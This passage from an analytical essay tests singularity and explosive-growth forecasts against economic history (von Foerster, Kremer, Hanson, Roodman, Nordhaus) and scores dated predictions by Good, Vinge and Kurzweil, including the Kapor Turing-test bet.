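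Altman and More both expect the change to be continuous, so they agree about its shape more than their titles suggest. They differ over how much the rest of society will slow it down. Altman imagined robots that run whole supply chains and build more robots, which would remove many of the delays More had in mind.

Another reader doubted that technological change was accelerating. American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. The reader also claimed that growth was faster in the earlier of any two equal and consecutive periods since 1950. This was overstated, because productivity grew faster from 1995 to 2005 than in the decade before, but the 35-year comparison still fits poorly with a smooth acceleration in the economy. More, who apparently wrote the reply, conceded that recent decades did "little to support the singularity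 idea as a smooth exponential". He pointed out that many enthusiasts expected a break in the trend instead, and allowed that AI might yet produce faster growth, "but so far we have seen no sign".

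## Tests against economic history, 1960 to 2021

More and his reader were arguing about seventy years of American productivity, a record so short that steady exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a lull between two bursts of acceleration. Several researchers have therefore used estimates of world population and output that go back thousands of years. The best-known early attempt predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

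### The doomsday equation

Biologists often describe animal populations with a logistic curve, because animals in a confined space compete for food and multiply more slowly as their number rises. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different. People can communicate, so a larger population might form a stronger coalition against nature and grow faster as a result. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

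N = (1.79 × 10^11) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost 1/x again, so each doubling takes about half the time left until 2026.87. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
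| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

Population stayed slightly above the formula's predictions for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that it was still above them in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday.

By the late 1970s, population growth was slower than the formula required, nearly two decades before the population itself fell behind. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7 per cent in 1968. Actual growth peaked that year at 2.1 per cent and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

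Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the 1960s and has little more than two today. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that a central control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", could hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. In most countries families shrank without such control, as more children survived, cities grew, and women gained schooling and contraception.

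On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The fitted date's 5.5-year margin of error is too small to explain the formula's failure. Moving doomsday to 2032 and keeping the other numbers the same still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

The exact day is not a serious forecast. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The prediction was also conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left out that condition.

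The paper made one argument for trusting the date. With the population estimates of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and by 1960 the uncertainty was down to about 10. Most of this improvement comes from being closer to the date, since all four errors are between about 14 and 25 per cent of the time that was left.

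### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation of why population growth speeds up. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, as Malthus believed, that people turn any extra food into extra children until they are back at subsistence. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

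Kremer also tested the idea on societies that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. As the idea predicts, the larger populations had advanced further by 1500, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. These are very few cases, and the places differed in much besides population.

The mechanism explains why the doomsday formula could work for so long and then fail. It depends on people turning extra output into extra children, and in the twentieth century they increasingly turned it into higher incomes instead. Kremer's model allowed for this. But ideas could still speed up growth if richer societies pay for more research or build machines that do it, so later researchers mostly studied output rather than population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rates of output and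 population have both risen roughly in line with their size over the long run.

### Hanson's two kinds of growth

Robin Hanson approached the question through investment. In April 1998, a few months before his debate with Vinge, he finished *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper on what it would take for an economy to grow explosively. Hanson (1998) used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid economic growth, with or without superhuman minds.

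In his model, an economy can grow in a slow mode or a fast one. In the slow mode, people's patience sets the return on investment. When technology creates more good projects, investors compete to start each of them as soon as it looks worthwhile, so they save more but earn about the same return. In the fast mode, savings are already close to their limit, and better technology raises the return itself. With Hanson's figures for patience, risk and population growth, the relation is:

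total return = 1.6% / (0.5 − s), and growth = s × total return

Here s is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital. Hanson estimated that it was 34 per cent in 1995, which gives a total return of 10 per cent and economic growth of 3.4 per cent a year. At 45 per cent, growth is 14 per cent a year, and at 49 per cent it is 78 per cent. He estimated that the share had been 7 per cent in 1750 and had risen fairly steadily since. If it kept rising, it would approach the limit around 2150.

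The 0.5 in the formula is the share of a project's benefits that goes to the investor, and Hanson admitted that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily. The model also estimates only the return investors would require, not whether engineers could supply it. For growth of 78 per cent a year, even the worst project that anyone undertook would have to return 160 per cent. A technology that improved only one industry could not raise returns that much across the economy. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, for example, it would make little immediate difference, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Hanson thought that no technology up to then had been broad enough, though the combined effect of all new technologies might eventually be.

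### A few sudden changes of pace

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a combination of three exponentials fit 54 estimates of world output over two million years more closely than a hyperbola did. The average error was 1.7 per cent for the exponentials and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
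|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

Hanson's formula can account for the late date for industry because it allows one mode to replace another suddenly or slowly. Farming competed with hunting for land and replaced it quickly. Industry and farming complemented each other, so the change to industry took centuries, and around 2000 the economy was still doubling only about every 15 years.

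If a fourth mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double in about two weeks. Any start date is much less certain. The industrial mode had already produced more doublings than farming or hunting, which suggested the next jump was due in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson preferred to say only that a jump was likely within a century. In March 2000, he announced a revision of the paper to the Extropians' list under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), and wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" after all.

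The exponentials would probably have fitted better than the hyperbola even if growth had really been hyperbolic, because three exponentials and the two transitions between them need eight fitted numbers, while a hyperbola needs two or three. A better test is whether a model predicts data that were not used to fit it. Hanson tried this by using only the figures up to 1900. A version with four simple exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, and it grew 37-fold. The version in the table, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the transition to industry forty years too late.

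In Hanson's preferred model, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so the economy should then have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year and speeding up. But world output grew by less than 4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. The industrial mode may already have reached its full speed, in which case a jump of the same size would lead to a slower fourth mode than the model predicts.

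This affects a figure Hanson later gave to a wider audience. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he called the farming and industrial revolutions singularities, or overwhelming departures from earlier trends. He wrote that growth sped up by between 60 and 250 times at each, and that a similar change would make an economy that doubles every 15 years double in "a week to a month". But speedups of that size would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. His figure roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, the one in the table, which the world economy has never reached.

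Hanson's estimates also changed from version to version. He had told the Extropians in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), to expect a doubling time of one month to four years. All of these figures come from two past transitions, one of which predates record-keeping.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

In 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tested the hyperbola again with better statistical methods, using estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated any departure from it as error. Roodman included random shocks in the growth process itself, so that a plague or a war could set the economy back for centuries.

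In his model, the growth rate rises with roughly the square root of output, so an economy four times as large grows about twice as fast. This feedback is weaker than in the doomsday formula, where doubling the population about doubles its growth rate, but as Moravec had shown, it is still enough to reach infinity on a finite date.

Roodman showed with a simple example how standard economics can produce such growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each is used twice as productively. The economy then has four times as much to invest, which raises each of the four from 2 units to 6 and multiplies output by nine. Most growth models avoid this result because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, whatever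 people spend on it. That assumption fits the steady growth of rich countries in the last century or so, but it does not explain the earlier acceleration.

In Roodman's simulations from 2019, output became infinite on almost every path. The median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. A version of the curve without the shocks reaches $500 trillion in 2037. To reach that level from $74 trillion in 2019, output would have to grow by an average of 11 per cent a year, about three times as fast as it had since 2000.

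To find where the curve went wrong, Roodman also fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked how unusual the next figure was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths, and the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Random shocks around a smooth hyperbola should not produce runs of misses like these. The industrial revolution looks more like a break from the earlier trend, and growth since then has been slower and steadier than the curve predicts.

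*Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times that show the same slowdown. After AD 1, world output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling, which ended in 1975, was the fastest, and the next one took 20 years.

### How much of the early data is real

All of these fits depend on figures for periods when almost nobody counted people, let alone output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) investigated the sources of these figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for the ten thousand years before 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological data and found little sign that growth had sped up steadily before modern times. He concluded that growth clearly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but that a single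 increase in the growth rate explained this at least as well as hyperbolic growth since the beginning of farming.

Errors in estimates of early populations can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. In widely used estimates by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. But if there were really 255 million people in AD 1, 50 percent more than estimated, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to 2,040, which looks like a slowdown.

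In his reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to show an acceleration. But he did not think that discarding them favoured the view that growth rose in sudden jumps. Growth since 1500, the period with the best data, sped up over several centuries, and three separate exponentials fit this pattern poorly. He also thought that people believed in a few great revolutions largely because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusted in the figures.

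In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, since a weaker effect of size on growth would also make output infinite in finite time. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and put significant weight on all of them being in the past. But he noted that Hanson's modes also lead to infinity if they continue. For example, if each mode is a hundred times faster than the one before and lasts for ten doublings, a mode that doubles output every two weeks will end after 20 weeks, the next will take about a day and a half, and infinitely many will fit into less than five months. A forecaster who rejects the hyperbola in favour of jumps still has to explain why the jumps would stop.

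The long record rules out a single exponential, because the economy once took a thousand years to double and now takes twenty. It does not rule out a noisy hyperbola or a few jumps, and the choice between them depends mostly on the centuries with the worst data. For the half-century since about 1970, a plain exponential describes the world economy better than a hyperbola.

### Nordhaus looks for early signs

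In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, and asked what signs should be visible beforehand. He thought the answer depended on how easily computers and software, which he called information capital, can replace the other inputs to production.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can use one input in place of another. It is above 1 if they can substitute easily, and below 1 if they need both inputs. Suppose that information capital and labour start out equally important, and information capital then increases a millionfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.8, output rises 14-fold and can never rise more than 16-fold, because labour becomes a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of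 1.25, it rises about 42,000-fold. A forecaster may therefore learn little about the economy from the price of computing, even if it falls for decades.

In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth stayed moderate for decades and went off the chart after about 70 years. Nordhaus then looked for the early stages of this pattern in American data:

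| What should happen before a singularity | Result | Time left if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | none given |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | none given |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Positive | about 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly | none given |
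| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | more than 100 years |
| Productivity accelerates in other industries, revealing gains from computing that statistics miss | Negative | none given |

He also tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that were improving fastest, which would speed up economic growth, though not without limit. Instead, they shifted their spending slightly away from goods whose prices fell quickly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

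Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He changed his list of tests between drafts. One version, given in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes falling prices for capital goods and faster wage growth. Capital prices were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

The tests are good at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity, because in Nordhaus's simulation the signs build up over decades. They are much weaker at detecting a sudden one. Nordhaus assumed that the elasticity stays the same, though he saw no reason why it should. If machines learned to do most of the work that now needs people, the elasticity could rise within a few years, and the income and investment figures from before the change would look normal. His projected dates, a century or more away, assume that no such change happens.

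### Jumps in single technologies

Two transitions are too few to show how often trends break, but individual technologies offer many more cases. In 2020, AI Impacts published a survey of 37 technological trends. Its researchers calculated how many years each advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and called it a large discontinuity if the answer was at least a century. They found ten events that clearly qualified, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, and the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times more energy for its weight than any earlier explosive.

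The 37 trends contained ten large jumps, so such breaks are uncommon but not extremely rare. The true rate is probably lower, since the researchers looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, and some of the records cover thousands of years. A jump in one technology also does not necessarily disrupt the economy. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no single invention had much effect on world output between 1950 and 2003, a period that includes the spread of the computer.

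### What a forecaster could have used

For the economy as a whole, the base rate of transitions depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts years or doublings of output. Hanson's two transitions happened in about two million years, so the chance of another in any given century is about 1 in 10,000. But output has doubled only about 26 times in that period (nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry), so the chance per doubling is about 1 in 13. If the economy doubles every 20 years, the chance of a transition within a century is then about a third.

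Counting by doublings makes more sense if breaks come from new ideas, since a larger economy produces more new ideas each year. The same is true if new ways of producing things become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. Neither is certain, and two events are too few to settle the question. But a forecaster who extends the exponential in effect puts the chance of a break at zero, which no way of counting supports.

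A forecaster can also treat the date when a fitted curve reaches infinity as the latest date by which the curve must fail, and other knowledge can often set an earlier limit. Few human populations have grown by much more than 4 per cent a year through births alone, and the doomsday formula requires 4 per cent growth in 2002. A demographer in 1960 could therefore have said with great confidence that the formula would fail by about 2002, a quarter of a century before its doomsday date. It failed in the mid-1990s.

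The actual outcome depends on factors the curve leaves out. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output no longer reached infinity, but it still exploded and then collapsed. Allowing for the time people need to adopt inventions would also have kept output finite, though enormous. World population followed neither path. It kept growing, but more and more slowly, and a demographer who had only the 1960 curve could not have known whether to expect famine or smaller families.

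## How the dated forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the singularity are harder to score than forecasts of world population, because most forecasters gave a date without saying exactly what would count as the event. In the table below, a forecast is a miss if its date has passed and the event, as the forecaster described it, has not happened. Near misses and later revisions earn no credit.

| Forecaster | Claim and date | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
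|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that redesign themselves, 1978 | Personal guess | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probable than not | Personal judgement | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by March 2023, and the end of the human era soon after | Hardware trend, then a break | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Hardware trend, then a break | Open; the early limit held |
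| Clemmensen, 1996 | The singularity by 2006 | Expected break | Missed |
| Broderick, 1997 | The Spike around 2050, perhaps as early as 2030 | Expected break | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 of computing matches a human brain by 2023 | Trend | Missed on his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes a strict Turing test by the end of 2029 | Trend | Open |
| More, 2002 | A Surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100 | Trend, slowed by institutions | Open; the early limit held |
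| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Trend | Open |

All five forecasts whose final dates have passed were wrong. They include a pure trend forecast and a pure forecast of a break, so the table gives no reason to prefer either method. The table also provides little evidence about the later dates. If the singularity came in 2029, these five would still be wrong, but several of the others would be right.

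Good had the least evidence for his forecast. In a 1962 passage quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he offered his date "for what it is worth" and gave a cost estimate equivalent to between $50 million and $5 billion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite his forecast as an example of a prediction based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

When Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, nobody could have built a machine more intelligent than people in general. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he promised only the "technological means", and someone could argue that these existed because the chips and training methods behind the models of 2026 were already available. But nobody yet knew how to assemble them into such a machine. His wider range looks more defensible, and it still had six years to run when he died in 2024. Models now prove theorems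 that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they remain unreliable at other work. His single threshold does not allow for a machine that is far above people at one task and below them at another.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's hardware forecast should be the easiest to check, since it needs only a price and a speed. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) checked an earlier version, in which a device costing about $6,000 would match the brain by 2019, at 20 million billion calculations a second. It compared that speed with the 11 trillion of an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 and concluded that he was off by a factor of about 1,000, though those figures give about 1,800. The desktop was a poor choice because Nvidia's RTX 2080, a graphics card on sale since September 2018 for $699, did about 10 trillion.

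Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, is a fairer test for the 2023 date. Prices had risen by about 70 per cent since Kurzweil made the forecast in 2001, so his $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,700, enough to buy one card but not the rest of the computer.

The card can do more calculations per second when they are less precise. In the time it takes to multiply 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, it can multiply 16 times as many 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, but neural networks work well with rough numbers.

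Estimates of the brain's computing power vary even more. Moravec put it at about 10^14 calculations a second in the late 1990s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Kurzweil used 10^16 in 2005, and 10^19 for simulating every neuron in detail. The table shows what share of a brain's computing power the card supplies at its advertised peak speed.

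| Numbers used | Operations per second | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^16 | Brain at 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 83% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | 660% | 66% | 7% | 0.007% |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1,300% | 130% | 13% | 0.013% |

So $1,000 bought the computing power of either 13 brains or less than a hundred-thousandth of one. Using Kurzweil's own estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, the forecast was too high by a factor of between 8 and 120. The lower figure is probably closer to what he meant, because he chose to count simple neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards. But it slightly understates the error, because Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, whereas Kurzweil counted one calculation each time a signal crossed a connection.

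The card's successor, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at $1,999 with almost exactly the same number of operations per dollar, at both 32 and 4 bits. Under Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar should have grown more than fivefold between the two launches. If it had kept doubling every year, the eightfold shortfall would have been minor, since three more years would have closed it. List prices are an imperfect measure because demand for AI chips lets Nvidia charge more, but his forecast was about prices.

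Kurzweil's missed hardware forecast matters less to his other dates than he would have expected. AI developers ran thousands of expensive chips together and improved their algorithms instead of waiting for a cheap computer to match the brain's processing power. If a machine does reach human level in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though the hardware trend he derived it from had already fallen behind.

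### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the most carefully specified in the table, because he had to agree its terms with an opponent. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen foundation. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would. He doubted that a machine could convincingly impersonate a person without having had a body and a human life.

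Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules of the wager in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

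The ranking is stricter than it looks. If the judges could only guess which contestant was the machine, it would have the same chance as each person of finishing in the top two. It would therefore pass about half of all trials, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three trials, and the two men left a committee to write the detailed procedures without saying how many the computer has to pass. The committee's choice could decide the bet, because if the machine had a 60 per cent chance in each trial of a three-trial session, it would pass all three about one time in five, but at least one more than nine times in ten.

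Kurzweil has not tried to claim success on weak evidence. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Modern models do far better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges spent five minutes talking to a person and to GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet gives a judge two hours to find a weakness. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

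### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's best-known score, 86 per cent, comes from his own grading. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The 86 per cent combines the first two groups. His admirers still use the figure, and a 2026 newsletter advertising an afternoon with him was headlined *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

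In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions from the same book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

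Much of the gap comes from how generously the rater reads each prediction. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He counted cameras and music players as computers when judging his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards. He accepted a single specialised example as proof that a predicted product existed, whereas a rater who had never seen one in a shop might well mark the prediction false. He also allowed some predictions a few extra years, arguing that he had made them for decades, not particular years.

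The score also depends on how a marker divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A marker who counts this as two predictions gives him one miss and one hit, though the second required no foresight. Many of his other predictions are right or wrong together because they all depend on computers getting faster.

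Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His judgement of Kurzweil's self-assessment is better supported than his judgement of the forecasting. Nobody had asked other informed people in 1999 to predict the same things, so we have no baseline for judging how hard the predictions were.

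In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, using 34 raters and 105 statements. The results were clearly worse, with raters judging statements plainly false about half the time. All the raters agreed on five statements, which they rated false and which all concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One reader of the earlier study noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. This pattern is awkward for Kurzweil because his case for the singularity relies on hardware trends.

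The programmer Dan Luu scored a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and found only 7 per cent correct. The most useful part of his critique concerns life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu found that the real increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

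Percentages like these also mix safe predictions with daring ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by separating easier tasks from harder ones. In each of five areas, it gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for his 147 predictions, so a reader cannot tell how many he should have expected to get wrong.

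### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, had already studied a broader collection of forecasts. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. They then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose.

Kevin Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This is evidence against the idea that fear of death generally sets the dates. Max More comes close to fitting the law, but without much sign of wishful thinking. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he noted that he would be in his 80s or 90s by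 the middle of the century and hoped he was being "unduly pessimistic".

The second explanation is that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away, soon enough to be exciting but late enough not to hurt their careers. The predictions fit this explanation better than the first. About a third fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Several entries in the table above also fit. Good's first date was 16 years ahead, Kurzweil's $1,000 brain 22, and the middle of Vinge's range 24.

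Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, researchers working on general AI were the most likely to predict it 10 to 25 years ahead. That range included 54 per cent of their predictions, against 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else.

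When people predict "in twenty years" every year, their forecast is weaker evidence, but that doesn't make it false, because one year they will be right.

Armstrong and Sotala also explained why trends can mislead. People are fairly good at predicting "grind", or progress that comes from steady work and money, but bad at predicting insight. Anyone who uses Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive is assuming that AI needs only grind, and has to show that no new ideas are required. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They doubted that anyone could sensibly estimate when a proof would come, though they took the conjecture's age as a hint that it was not imminent. In 2026, however, AI models proved several other conjectures that had been open for decades. If large amounts of computing can produce insights,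 the distinction is less useful to forecasters, because some insights then depend on grind.

### The sceptics' record

Many sceptics never gave a date, so nobody can score their accuracy. Horgan's charge of "escapist" fantasy and Lanier's charge of dogma are judgements about believers, and almost no event could disprove them.

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would fail at least three of five tests in 2029, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that other experts had raised the pool to $500,000 but Musk had not replied. The tests would require AI to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.

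The sceptics could already lose on the last of these tests, which asks for any proof in the literature. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published a machine-found proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dated from 1991. A version in the proof-checking language Lean existed the day after the model found the proof. One proof does not meet the test, but it would have looked remarkable in 2022. The sceptics are safer on the kitchen test, because the best robot results come from much tidier places. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that a humanoid packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Under the table's rules, the bet is open, like Kapor's.

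In a bet with an earlier deadline, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that AI would not reach certain benchmark scores by 2026. One of them wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very probably lose. He had not noticed when he made the bet that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed a lot. He would have forecast better by extending those trends, which required no theory of an intelligence explosion.

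### Vinge's warning signs

Trend forecasters can check their curves every year. People who expect a break in the trend have less obvious evidence to look for beforehand, but Vinge named three signs in his replies to the 1998 discussion.

The first concerned how engineers build large systems. If they kept to deterministic engineering, in which somebody specifies each step, Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, his half-serious law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the singularity was probably on its way. He also thought that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

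This sign has appeared nearly on time. In 2012, fourteen years after Vinge wrote, a neural network trained on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the approach soon spread through AI. Developers do not write the steps such a network follows. They adjust its billions of connections by trial and error until it performs well, then study the result much as biologists study an organism. Vinge expected people to accept unpredictability even in life-critical systems, since they had long relied on animals. Passengers now ride in driverless cars that depend on neural networks. Banks and airlines still run on ordinary code, but Vinge was writing about the most powerful systems.

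It was a good test because he said in advance which observation would favour each outcome, and in 1998 the answer was far from obvious. The result doesn't quite refute Murphy's Counterpoint. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's errors fall by a similar proportion each time its developers multiply the computing power by ten, which resembles the law. Vinge himself called the law "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure a system's effectiveness. Whether the law holds depends on the measure, since a small fall in a model's error rate can be the difference between a failed proof and a complete one.

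His second sign was true and lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. This has not appeared. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Fortune reported the same month that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies blamed on AI, little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of American jobs. Hiring had stalled, so unemployment could rise, but it would have to stay high for several years before a forecaster could call it persistent.

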